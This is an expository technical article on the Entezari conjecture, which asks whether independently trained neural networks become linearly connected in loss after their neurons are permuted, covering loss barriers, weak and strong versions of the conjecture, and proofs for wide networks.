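# The Entezari conjecture: do independently trained neural networks share one low-loss region once their neurons are reordered?

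## Loss barriers and the reordering of neurons

The Entezari conjecture, proposed in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021), is that most networks trained separately on the same task share a single region of good solutions once their neurons are put in a matching order. If it is right, the space of trained networks is much simpler than it looks, and people could train several networks separately, reorder their neurons, average their weights and get a network that still works. Averaging without reordering ordinarily fails badly.

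### Weights, loss and the random seed

A layered neural network turns an input $x$, say the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Starting from $z_1 = x$, each layer computes

$$z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Here $W_\ell$ is a table of numbers (the weights), $b_\ell$ is a list of offsets (the biases), and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that acts on each entry separately. The function $\sigma$ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Each entry of a hidden layer's output comes from one neuron, or unit, and the number of neurons is the layer's width. A network made only of layers of this form is a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

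The list $\theta$ of all a network's weights and biases gives its position in weight space, which has one dimension per entry. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this research, has about 274,000 weights and biases. The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, so it gives every point in weight space a height.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) searches for weights that give a low loss. It starts at random weights, finds the direction in which the loss on a small batch of training examples falls fastest, moves the weights a little that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. A random seed fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples and any random cropping or flipping of the images. Two runs with different seeds end at different weights but reach nearly the same performance. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts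 this similarity in performance among the things a theory of SGD should explain.

### Permutation symmetry

Part of the difference between those points is bookkeeping. The neurons of a hidden layer have no natural order: swap two of them, carry their incoming and outgoing weights along, and the network computes exactly what it did before. In symbols, let $P$ be a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones that reorders a list. Replace

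$$W_\ell' = P W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell' = P b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1} P^\top$$

and leave everything else alone. Since $\sigma$ treats every entry alike, it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it. The hidden layer therefore outputs the same numbers in a new order, and the $P^\top$ in the next layer puts them back. The observation is old. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit it to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

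A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings, and these counts multiply across layers, so an MLP has at least $\prod_\ell n_\ell!$ equivalent versions (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). For a layer of 512 neurons, $n!$ is about $10^{1166}$. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{3498}$ copies for an MLP with three such layers and $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, compared with perhaps $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. All the copies have the same loss, and which one a training run reaches depends only on the seed.

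Networks have other symmetries too. With ReLU, one can double a neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones without changing the output. Entezari and colleagues set this rescaling aside, arguing that SGD tends towards balanced weights and so settles on a particular scaling. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring rescaling, though it rests on a tendency of SGD rather than a theorem about all networks. It doesn't extend to the ordering of neurons, because SGD is equally likely to reach every permutation of a solution.

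### The barrier between two networks

To compare two trained networks $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, walk along the straight line between them. Each point $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is itself a network, whose every weight is a blend of the two corresponding weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds what one would get by blending the two endpoint losses in the same proportion:

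$$B(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \sup_{\alpha}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big(\alpha L(\theta_1)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\big)\Big].$$

Entezari and colleagues use this interpolated version. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) had earlier used classification error and subtracted the mean of the two endpoint values from the highest value on the line. The two versions agree when the endpoints are equally good. If the endpoints have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises evenly between them, the mean version gives a barrier of 0.2 and the interpolated version gives zero. The interpolated version seems better here, since there is no hump to cross. The choice hardly matters for two runs of the same training recipe.

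Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero (a "mode" is a trained solution). The cutoff is a convention. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced points on the line and accepted any barrier under 2 percentage points of error. Entezari and colleagues mostly evaluated only the midpoint, having found that the value there differed from the true maximum by less than $10^{-4}$.

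A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, as a disc does and a horseshoe does not. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) defines a basin as a convex set of weights over which the loss stays nearly constant and just outside which it rises. In practice, researchers say that two networks share a basin when the loss stays low along the straight line between them. This test is somewhat weaker. It is necessary for a convex basin but not sufficient, because the loss can be low along all three sides of a triangle between networks and still rise in the middle. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) plots the loss over such triangles for text classifiers and finds small bumps.

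### A barrier made by order alone

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how reordering creates a barrier. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

For positive $x$, the first term is $x$ and the second is zero. For negative $x$, the first term is zero and the second is $-(-x) = x$, so $f(x) = x$ everywhere. The incoming weights are $(1, -1)$ and the outgoing weights are $(1, -1)$.

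Swapping the neurons changes both lists to $(-1, 1)$, and the function is still $x$. If the task is to reproduce the input, both networks do so exactly.

Blend them, with weight $\alpha$ on the first. The incoming weights become $\alpha(1,-1) + (1-\alpha)(-1,1) = (c, -c)$ with $c = 2\alpha - 1$, and the outgoing weights become the same. The blended network computes

$$c\,\mathrm{relu}(cx) - c\,\mathrm{relu}(-cx) = c \cdot cx = (2\alpha-1)^2 x.$$

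At $\alpha = 3/4$ the output is a quarter of what it should be. At the midpoint it is zero for every input, because each neuron is the average of one that responds to positive inputs and one that responds to negative inputs, and the two cancel. For inputs whose mean square is 1, the squared-error loss along the line is $(1-(2\alpha-1)^2)^2$. This rises from 0 at each end to 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

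Undoing the swap removes the barrier, because the two networks are then identical. Two real training runs produce networks that differ in more than the order of their neurons, and it is an open question how much of the barrier between them reordering would remove.

### Curved paths

Before 2021, most work on this subject concerned paths that need not be straight. Freeman and Bruna (2016) proved in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a continuous path joins any two solutions whose loss is at most $\lambda$. The loss along this path never exceeds the larger of $\lambda$ and a quantity $\epsilon$, which shrinks as the network gets larger relative to the difficulty of the task.

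Two groups independently found such paths in full-sized image classifiers in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two networks from different random starts, held both fixed, and joined them by a curve with a single adjustable point $\theta$. At each step they picked a random position on the curve, computed the loss of the network there, and adjusted $\theta$ to lower that loss. With VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the endpoints had test errors of about 7%. The error rose to 90% on the straight line between them, the same as random guessing among ten classes, but never went above about 7% on the trained curve.

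*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) used a method from molecular physics that treats the path between two minima as a chain of points and moves the points sideways to reduce the loss until the chain lies in a valley. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, test error rose from 8.5% at the minima to 8.9% at the worst point on the path. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima form one connected region of low loss.

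This is much weaker than the Entezari conjecture, as the two-neuron example shows once it has a spare third neuron with all its weights at zero. The barrier on the straight line between the two orderings is still 1, because the spare stays at zero throughout. But the orderings are now also connected by a bent path on which the loss is exactly zero. First, the spare neuron's incoming weight changes to match the second neuron's, and the second neuron's outgoing weight shifts to the spare. The second neuron no longer affects the output, so its incoming weight can change from $-1$ to $1$, and the first neuron's outgoing weight can then shift to it. Now the first neuron doesn't affect the output, so its incoming weight can change to $-1$, and the spare's outgoing weight can shift to it. Finally, the spare's incoming weight returns to zero. The two neurons have changed places, and the output was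 $x$ throughout.

Draxler and colleagues described this manoeuvre for a different toy problem. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result from Şimşek and colleagues (2021) that, in a network of minimal size, adding one neuron per layer connects all the reordered copies of a perfect solution. Without the spare neuron, no path works, because the first neuron's incoming weight must pass through zero between $1$ and $-1$, and at that point the one remaining neuron can respond to only positive or only negative inputs. Freeman and Bruna used a similar two-neuron case to show that connectedness can fail. So a curved path between two solutions may reflect little more than spare capacity, which modern networks have plenty of.

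There are other reasons to discount curved paths. They can be chained, so a low path from A to B and another from B to C make a low path from A to C, whereas two low straight lines don't guarantee that the third is low. Curved paths also have to be searched for. In the method of Garipov and colleagues, the bend is a full set of network weights trained for the purpose, while a straight line has nothing to adjust. They also describe a path that needs no search in ReLU networks without batch normalization (a common step that rescales each layer's outputs). If all the weights shrink towards zero, with matching factors for the biases, the network's outputs shrink in proportion and its top guess stays the same. A path that shrinks one network to zero and then grows the other from zero therefore keeps accuracy intact everywhere except at zero. The training loss does rise along this path, which is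 why low loss is a better criterion than high accuracy.

A curved path doesn't help with averaging. The average of two networks is the midpoint of the straight line between them, so the loss has to be low along that line.

### Straight paths between related networks

Before 2021, researchers had found straight lines of low loss between networks that shared the early part of their training. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with a different random order of examples and different random image distortions. They then measured the error along the line between the two trained networks.

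With $k = 0$ the copies shared only their starting weights. The error on the line rose by less than a percentage point for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, but it rose to the level of random guessing for every larger network. The barrier disappeared in the larger networks when the copies shared enough training before splitting, regardless of the randomness afterward. ResNet-20 needed 3% of its training in common, VGG-16 needed 1.5%, and ResNet-50 needed 20% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. Late splits also leave the copies less time to drift apart, so the experimenters repeated the test for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with a full-length training run after every split. The results were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

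Their wider interest was pruning. The "lottery ticket" hypothesis holds that a large network contains a sparse subnetwork that could have been trained to full accuracy on its own. They found that the sparsest subnetworks reached full accuracy only when two copies of the same subnetwork, trained with different randomness, ended up linearly connected.

Neyshabur and colleagues saw the same contrast in image classifiers. They found a barrier between two runs that started from the same random weights, but none when both runs started from the same pre-trained weights, meaning weights already trained on another task. Later work suggests that the early phase of training is even more sensitive. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all the randomness from training, so that two copies of a ResNet-20 would have followed identical paths. Changing a single weight in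 one copy at the start was enough to produce a barrier. Small changes made just 0.5% of the way through training had far less effect.

Networks trained from separate random starts share no phase of training. Entezari and colleagues measured the barriers between such networks before any reordering, using classification error on the training data. A wide MLP with one hidden layer had a barrier of 0.02 on handwritten digits but 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 0.90, about as high as it can be with ten classes.

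## What the conjecture says, in its weaker and stronger forms

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these barriers come almost entirely from the order of the neurons. Informally, they proposed that the neurons of most SGD solutions can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of those solutions. They called this bold, and argued that proposing strong conjectures and trying to disprove them is a good way to do science. Their formal version doesn't match the informal one, which matters because most of the later experiments and proofs support only the weakest reading.

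### The formal statement

Let $\pi$ stand for a choice of one reordering for each hidden layer, and $\pi[\theta]$ for the network $\theta$ after that reordering. Conjecture 1 is then that there is a width $h$ such that, for any network at least that wide, there is a set $S$ of weights and a function $Q$ that assigns a permutation to each network in $S$, with

$$B\big(Q(\theta_1)[\theta_1],\ \theta_2\big) \approx 0 \quad \text{for all } \theta_1, \theta_2 \in S,$$

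and an SGD solution lies in $S$ with high probability.

The conjecture doesn't give a value for the threshold $h$, so a barrier between two narrow networks is not a counterexample. The threshold presumably depends on the task and the kind of network, and *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2024) restates the conjecture that way.

The conjecture allows exceptions outside the set $S$. Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand two good networks that no reordering connects, and noted that this doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only solutions that SGD reaches.

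"With high probability" refers to the random seed. If a single run lands in $S$ 99% of the time, two independent runs both land there 98% of the time, but fifty runs all do so only about 61% of the time. The conjecture doesn't specify the probability or the training recipe, and the recipe can greatly affect the loss barrier that remains after alignment. When Sonthalia and colleagues aligned pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this barrier averaged 0.38 for networks trained with SGD and 1.37 for networks trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD.

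There is also no agreed tolerance for "≈ 0", and the barrier can be measured in training error, test error or something else. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok et al., 2024) calls two networks "essentially" connected when a permutation greatly lowers the barrier, in one experiment from about 70% to between 3% and 8%.

The conjecture considers only permutation symmetries, because Entezari and colleagues expected SGD to resolve the scaling symmetry by itself. Ainsworth and colleagues are less sure that the other symmetries can be ignored. They note that features can also move between layers, and that nobody knows how much this matters.

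### One permutation for every partner

The formula above reorders only $\theta_1$, and the permutation $Q(\theta_1)$ doesn't depend on $\theta_2$. So a single reordered copy of $\theta_1$ has to connect to every other network in $S$, with those networks left as SGD produced them. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that this is stronger than the informal version, which allows both networks to be reordered.

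Setting $\theta_2 = \theta_1$ shows that the reordered copy of $\theta_1$ must have no barrier with the original. Two straight lines of low loss therefore connect $\theta_1$ to its reordered copy and that copy to $\theta_2$. As Sharma and colleagues observe, the networks in $S$ would then already be joined by low-loss paths with a single corner, without reordering either network.

The formula also has a stranger consequence. Train $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ independently and let $\pi = Q(\theta_1)$. Since SGD reaches every ordering equally often, and $\pi$ depends only on $\theta_1$, the reordered network $\pi[\theta_2]$ is just as likely to lie in $S$ as $\theta_2$ itself. So $\theta_1$ and $\pi[\theta_2]$ will usually both lie in $S$, and the formula gives

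$$B\big(\pi[\theta_1],\ \pi[\theta_2]\big) \approx 0.$$

Reordering both networks in the same way reorders every network on the line between them without changing any of their losses, so $B(\theta_1, \theta_2) \approx 0$. Taken literally, the formal conjecture implies that most pairs of sufficiently wide networks are connected without any reordering.

This is almost certainly not what its proposers meant, and the informal version is the better guide to their intended claim. In their experiments they used all the reordered copies of one trained network as a stand-in for $S$, and wrote that it satisfies the conjecture. It does satisfy the informal version, because one can put every copy back in the original order. But the formal version allows no barrier between any two of the copies, and they measured large barriers between such copies.

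### Weak, strong and simultaneous connectivity

The informal version is still ambiguous, because it leaves open whether a network may use a different permutation for each partner. Sharma and colleagues separated the possibilities:

| Version | Requirement | What the permutation may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | For every $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ there is a $\pi$ with $B(\theta_1, \pi[\theta_2]) \approx 0$ | Both networks |
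| Strong | There is a function $Q'$ such that, for every $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, $B(Q'(\theta_1)[\theta_1], Q'(\theta_2)[\theta_2]) \approx 0$ | Only the network it reorders |
| Simultaneous weak | For every two sequences of networks there is a $\pi$ such that, at every step $t$, $B(\theta_{1,t}, \pi[\theta_{2,t}]) \approx 0$ | Both sequences, but not the step |
| Formal Conjecture 1 | For every $\theta_1$ there is a $\pi$ such that, for every $\theta_2$, $B(\pi[\theta_1], \theta_2) \approx 0$ | Only $\theta_1$ |

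Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity. Given the function $Q'$, define

$$Q(\theta_1, \theta_2) = Q'(\theta_1)^{-1} Q'(\theta_2).$$

The two reordered networks $Q'(\theta_1)[\theta_1]$ and $Q'(\theta_2)[\theta_2]$ have no barrier between them, and applying $Q'(\theta_1)^{-1}$ to both doesn't change that. The first network returns to $\theta_1$ and the second becomes $Q(\theta_1,\theta_2)[\theta_2]$, so the permutation $Q(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ reorders $\theta_2$ to remove the barrier between it and $\theta_1$.

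The reverse doesn't follow. Suppose a valley forms a ring of radius 1 around a hill of radius 0.7, and the only way to reorder a network moves it to the opposite point of the ring. Three networks sit at 0°, 60° and 120°. A straight line between points 60° apart stays at least 0.87 from the centre and misses the hill, while a line between points 120° apart comes within 0.5 and crosses it. The networks at 0° and 60° are therefore connected, as are those at 60° and 120°. Reordering the network at 120° moves it to 300°, which is 60° from the network at 0°, so every pair has a reordering that connects it. But whichever of its two positions each network takes, some pair ends up 120° apart, so no single choice of positions connects all three.

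What goes wrong is that the pairwise permutations disagree around the triangle. In general, strong connectivity holds exactly when one can choose the pairwise permutations so that

$$Q(\theta_1, \theta_2)\,Q(\theta_2, \theta_3) = Q(\theta_1, \theta_3)$$

for every three networks. If they satisfy this, one can pick any network as a reference, align all the others to it, and find them aligned with each other as well. People who want to average three or more networks need this consistency, whereas weak connectivity is enough for averaging two.

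Simultaneous weak connectivity concerns sequences, such as the successive checkpoints of two training runs, and requires one permutation to connect the two runs at every checkpoint. Sharma and colleagues report evidence for this claim and call it intermediate, but it isn't strictly between the other two. It still concerns only two runs at a time, and strong connectivity doesn't imply it, since $Q'$ may assign a different permutation to each checkpoint of the same run.

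Most of the literature is about the weak version. In both the theorem of Entezari and colleagues for random weights and the theorem for trained two-layer networks in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), the permutation is chosen after both networks are given. Recent papers, including *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025), also describe the conjecture itself as a claim about pairs. Sharma and colleagues regard this as a common misquotation of the formal text, though it fairly describes what people have mostly tested.

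### How the formal version relates to the others

The formal version immediately implies weak connectivity, because one can use the same $Q(\theta_1)$ for every partner. It is less clear whether it implies strong connectivity. Sharma and colleagues prove that it does by replacing $\theta_2$ in the formula with its reordered copy $Q(\theta_2)[\theta_2]$. This gives the definition of strong connectivity, but only if the reordered copy also belongs to $S$. Their main text lists this as an extra assumption, that the set of solutions is closed under permutation. In their appendix, the proposition covers "all classes" of networks, and the assumption appears only inside the proof. Conjecture 1 does not guarantee it, since $S$ may contain a network without containing all its reorderings.

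In the other direction, Sharma and colleagues argue that strong connectivity doesn't imply the formal version. Their example is a set of two networks that are reorderings of each other and have a barrier between them. Strong connectivity holds because the second network can be reordered into the first, and a network has no barrier with itself. For the formal version to hold, some reordered copy of the first network would have to connect to both. They argue that none can, but they again assume that the copy is one of the two networks in the set. A large network has many other orderings, and one of them might connect to both.

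Strong connectivity holds for the two orderings of the two-neuron network from the previous section, but the formal version of the conjecture fails. The network has no other orderings, and the barrier between these two is 1, so any copy of the network has a barrier with one of them. Sharma and colleagues conjecture that strong connectivity and the formal version are also not equivalent for realistic sets of SGD solutions, but they leave this open.

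### From connected pairs to a convex region

Even strong connectivity doesn't make the low-loss region convex, though people often describe the conjecture as the claim that all solutions lie in one convex basin after reordering. Entezari and colleagues wrote of a single basin, and Sonthalia and colleagues call the pairwise claim the "convexity conjecture", while acknowledging that stronger forms exist.

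The ring shows this too. If the hill shrinks to a radius of 0.4 and three networks are at 0°, 120° and 240°, the line between any two of them clears the hill, so strong connectivity holds without any reordering. But the average of all three is at the centre of the ring, on top of the hill.

Juneja and colleagues give a definition that rules this out. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, they call a convex set of weights an $\epsilon$-convex basin if, for any points $w_1, \dots, w_n$ in it and any non-negative $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ that sum to 1,

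$$L\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k w_k\Big) \le \epsilon + \sum_k \alpha_k L(w_k).$$

Strong connectivity guarantees this only for mixtures of two trained networks, not for mixtures of three or for lines that join a point on one connecting segment to a point on another. Sharma and colleagues correctly point this out in their appendix, although they write in their abstract that strong connectivity implies a convex landscape.

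Ainsworth and colleagues justify their tests by noting that a function is convex if it is convex along every straight line. That condition includes lines between arbitrary points, but their experiments covered only lines between trained networks.

A better test of convexity samples mixtures of many networks at once. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes such a test, first published in 2022, for networks that share the start of their training. It trains one network for a while, splits the run into many branches, trains each branch to the end, and measures the loss at random mixtures of the endpoints. When the split came late enough, the mixtures almost always had lower training loss than the endpoints, while another kind of random step away from the endpoints almost always raised it. With over 300 LeNet endpoints, the low-loss region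 extended in as many directions as that number of points allows. These branches needed no reordering, so the result doesn't test the conjecture, but the same sampling would work on independently trained networks after alignment.

Yunis also measured the share of training examples that every endpoint in such a region classified correctly. For networks that didn't fit their training data perfectly, this share was well below the accuracy of a typical endpoint, and the share common to several separately trained regions was lower still. Yunis takes this as a sign that permutations don't fully explain the similarity between regions. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because requiring more networks to agree can only lower the share, and the conjecture doesn't require connected networks to compute the same function. It is evidence against the looser idea that all solutions are the same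 function with its neurons reordered.

Sonthalia and colleagues propose a weaker condition for narrower networks, that the solutions form a star domain. This requires one solution $\theta^*$ that every other solution can reach, after its neurons are reordered, along a straight line of low loss. They present this as a relaxation of convexity, but it is also weaker than weak connectivity, under which any solution could serve as $\theta^*$.

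### What could count against the conjecture

One working permutation is enough to show that two networks are connected, but showing that they aren't requires ruling out every permutation. Entezari and colleagues put the practical limit for checking them all at 16 neurons in one hidden layer, which have about $2 \cdot 10^{13}$ orderings. Exhaustive search therefore works only for networks so small that a failure wouldn't count against the conjecture, which applies only above some width. Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that the conjecture is "essentially impossible to disprove for any realistically wide model architecture".

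Sharma and colleagues go further and treat a failed search as no evidence either way. This seems too strict. If a search reliably finds permutations that remove the barrier when they exist, its failure is some evidence that none exists. One can test this reliability by shuffling a network's neurons and checking whether the search can undo the shuffle. The search that Entezari and colleagues used couldn't remove the barriers between shuffled copies of the same VGG or ResNet, so its failure on independently trained ones is very weak evidence against the conjecture.

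The conjecture is also hard to refute because the width threshold $h$ is unspecified. Sonthalia and colleagues write that the conjecture "does not hold" for thin ResNets because barriers remained after weight matching, a fast but approximate way to align networks. Even if no better permutation existed, this result would show only that $h$ is larger than the width they tested.

A proof could still refute the conjecture, but it would have to show that, at arbitrarily large widths, a substantial fraction of the pairs SGD produces have a barrier under every permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that such a barrier exists for networks they built by hand rather than trained with SGD. Showing that two runs learned different functions wouldn't be enough, because networks that disagree on many examples can still have low loss between them.

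Experiments can make the conjecture less plausible without refuting it. The strongest evidence against it would be a barrier that stopped shrinking as networks got wider, measured with a search that had passed the shuffling check. The threshold width $h$ could still be larger than any width tested, but if it were larger than any network people train, the conjecture would be nearly useless in practice. The strong version could also fail while the weak one held, if the permutations that connect three networks in pairs could never be made consistent.

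The literal formal version is the easiest to test because it implies that wide networks connect without reordering, so there is no need to search for the right order. Ito and colleagues found something close to this. With ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, averaging two networks without aligning them lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, and in their very wide networks, randomly reordering the neurons before averaging did little harm. The loss barrier also nearly vanished, but only after they rescaled the averaged network's confidence. If very wide networks connect in any order, then connecting them after reordering is poor evidence that neuron order had prevented them from connecting.

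## What has been proved for wide networks

The conjecture is false for some pairs of good solutions, so a proof has to use some fact about the solutions that SGD reaches. Take a ReLU network with one hidden neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. Rescaling them to 100 and 0.01 leaves the outputs unchanged. Halfway between the two networks, the weights are 50.5 and 0.505, and multiplying them gives an output about 25.5 times too large. Larger rescaling factors raise the barrier without limit, and reordering can't help because there is only one neuron. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under some added assumptions, the barrier between two minima of a larger network can also be arbitrarily high, even with neuron permutations. They suggest that such pairs rarely appear in experiments because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

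The theorems in favour of the conjecture therefore assume something about how a network's weights are distributed, or derive it from the training process.

### Why matching incoming weights is enough

A network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} v_i\,\sigma(u_i \cdot x),$$

where $u_i$ lists the incoming weights of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its outgoing weight. Suppose a permutation gives every neuron in one network a partner in the other with nearly the same incoming weights. Anywhere on the line between the networks, the blended neuron then responds to inputs almost exactly as both partners do. The outgoing weights enter the sum linearly, so

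$$f_{\text{blend}}(x) \approx \alpha f_1(x) + (1-\alpha) f_2(x).$$

If the loss is convex in the output, as squared error is, the loss of this mixture is at most the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. The barrier is then close to zero, even if the paired neurons have completely different outgoing weights.

Whether such partners exist depends on how densely the neurons fill the space of possible incoming weights. Width helps because more neurons fill the space more densely. But halving the typical distance between neighbours takes twice as many neurons on a line, four times as many in a plane, and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions.

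### One hidden layer with random weights

Entezari and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about untrained networks, their Theorem 3.1. The network has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons. Each incoming weight is a uniform random number between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$, and each outgoing weight is one between $-1/\sqrt h$ and $1/\sqrt h$. For any input $x$ of length $\sqrt d$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random weights of both networks, some permutation of the second network gives

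$$\big|f_{\text{blend}}(x) - \alpha f_1(x) - (1-\alpha) f_2(x)\big| = \tilde O\big(h^{-1/(2d+4)}\big).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

The proof cuts the cube of possible incoming weights into small cells of side $2\xi$. Both networks put roughly equal numbers of neurons in each cell, so one can pair most neurons with a partner from the same cell, whose incoming weights each differ by at most $2\xi$. Some neurons are left over because the counts don't match exactly, and the proof pairs those arbitrarily. The outgoing weights have random signs and play no part in the pairing, so the errors of different neurons largely cancel. If $I$ is the set of leftover neurons, the squared deviation is at most about

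$$\frac{|I|}{h} + \xi^2 d.$$

Smaller cells bring partners closer together but leave more neurons without a partner. For fixed $d$, the proof bounds the share of neurons without a partner, $|I|/h$, by roughly $\xi^{-d} h^{-1/2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\xi^2$ gives $\xi \approx h^{-1/(2d+4)}$, which is the rate in the theorem.

This rate is extremely slow. With $d = 10$ inputs the exponent is $1/24$, so halving the bound takes about $2^{24}$ times the width, or 17 million times. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST handwritten digit, it takes $2^{1572}$ times the width, or about $10^{473}$. Earlier experiments cited by Ito and colleagues needed a width multiplier of 32 to connect ResNet-20 networks. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so the true deviation may shrink much faster, but the bound can't explain why connectivity appears at widths people can train.

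The larger limitation is that these networks are untrained. Entezari and colleagues call the setting very limited and think a more involved proof might cover the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, but they leave that to future work. Experiments also suggest that, in practice, the connection between networks depends on training. Ainsworth and colleagues found that networks at initialization were not connected after alignment, and that the barrier disappeared only after enough training.

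### One hidden layer after training

In *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, Ferbach and colleagues treat the neurons of a hidden layer as a random sample. Each neuron is a point whose coordinates are its weights, so a layer of width $N$ is a sample of $N$ points. If two training runs produce large samples from the same distribution, the two samples should lie close together.

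The Wasserstein distance measures how close they are. It comes from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one pile of material into the shape of another. For two clouds of $N$ equally weighted points, it is

$$\mathcal W_1 = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\theta_{A,i} - \theta_{B,\pi(i)}\big\|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all permutations. If one cloud has points at 1 and 4 and the other has points at 5 and 2, pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 gives an average distance of 1, while the other pairing gives 3, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. Optimal transport in general also allows splitting a point's mass among several destinations, but a theorem of Birkhoff implies that with equal points this never lowers the cost. The cheapest transport plan is therefore a permutation of neurons, and known results about how fast samples converge become results about alignment.

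To use this for trained networks, one has to show that training leaves the neurons nearly independent. Ferbach and colleagues do so in the mean-field regime, where the network computes the average

$$f(x) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

and takes small training steps. A neuron's next step depends on its own weights and on the network's output, which is an average over all the neurons. When $N$ is large, no single neuron affects this average much, and it follows nearly the same course in every run. Each neuron then moves almost as if the others were a fixed background, so neurons that start independent stay nearly independent. An equation determines how their distribution $\rho_t$ changes over training time $t$, which is the sum of the step sizes so far. After training for time $T$, both networks are close to samples of $N$ independent neurons from the same distribution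 $\rho_T$.

For a fixed training time, error tolerance and failure probability, the theorem applies to every sufficiently large width, with step sizes small enough for that width. With the required probability, some permutation keeps $f_{\text{blend}}$ within the tolerance of $\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2$ all along the line and for almost every input. A corollary gives the same kind of bound on the squared-error barrier.

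This result is much stronger than one about random weights, because the distribution comes from SGD and the neurons can move far from where they started. The main assumptions are bounded data, bounded initial weights drawn independently from the same distribution in both runs, and a smooth enough problem. The activation function must also be bounded, which excludes ReLU, although Ferbach and colleagues argue that it only has to be bounded over a large enough range. Both networks must train for the same time $T$.

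The theorem can require an enormous width, for two reasons. The distance between the two samples shrinks only as $N^{-1/s}$, where $s$ is slightly larger than the input dimension $d$. The difference between the real neurons and the idealized independent ones adds a term of roughly $e^{K(1+T)^3}/\sqrt N$, where $T$ is the training time and $K$ is an unspecified constant. If $K$ were 1, getting this term below 1 would take about 9 million neurons for $T=1$ and about $3\cdot10^{23}$ for $T=2$. The proof shows that a sufficient width exists for any fixed training time, but it provides little information about the widths and training times that people use.

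### Deep networks and the effective dimension of weights

Ferbach and colleagues also prove connectivity for deep networks, but for these they assume independence instead of deriving it. Within each layer, the neurons' lists of incoming weights must be independent draws from a common distribution. This is true at initialization, and their first theorem for deep networks assumes Gaussian weights.

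Their proof aligns the networks layer by layer from the input. Once it has matched the first hidden layer, it rearranges the second layer's incoming weights accordingly and matches the second layer's neurons, and so on. Every neuron in the second layer has one incoming weight for each neuron in the first, so the space that the second layer must fill has as many dimensions as the first layer has neurons. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the sufficient widths grow as

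$$\tilde m_\ell \approx \left(\frac{C_\ell}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\tilde m_{\ell-1}},$$

where $\tilde m_0$ is the number of inputs and $C_\ell$ depends on the layer and the depth. Ignoring the constants, five inputs and $\varepsilon = 1/2$ give 32 neurons in the first hidden layer, $2^{32}$ or about 4.3 billion in the second, and 2 to the power of 4.3 billion in the third.

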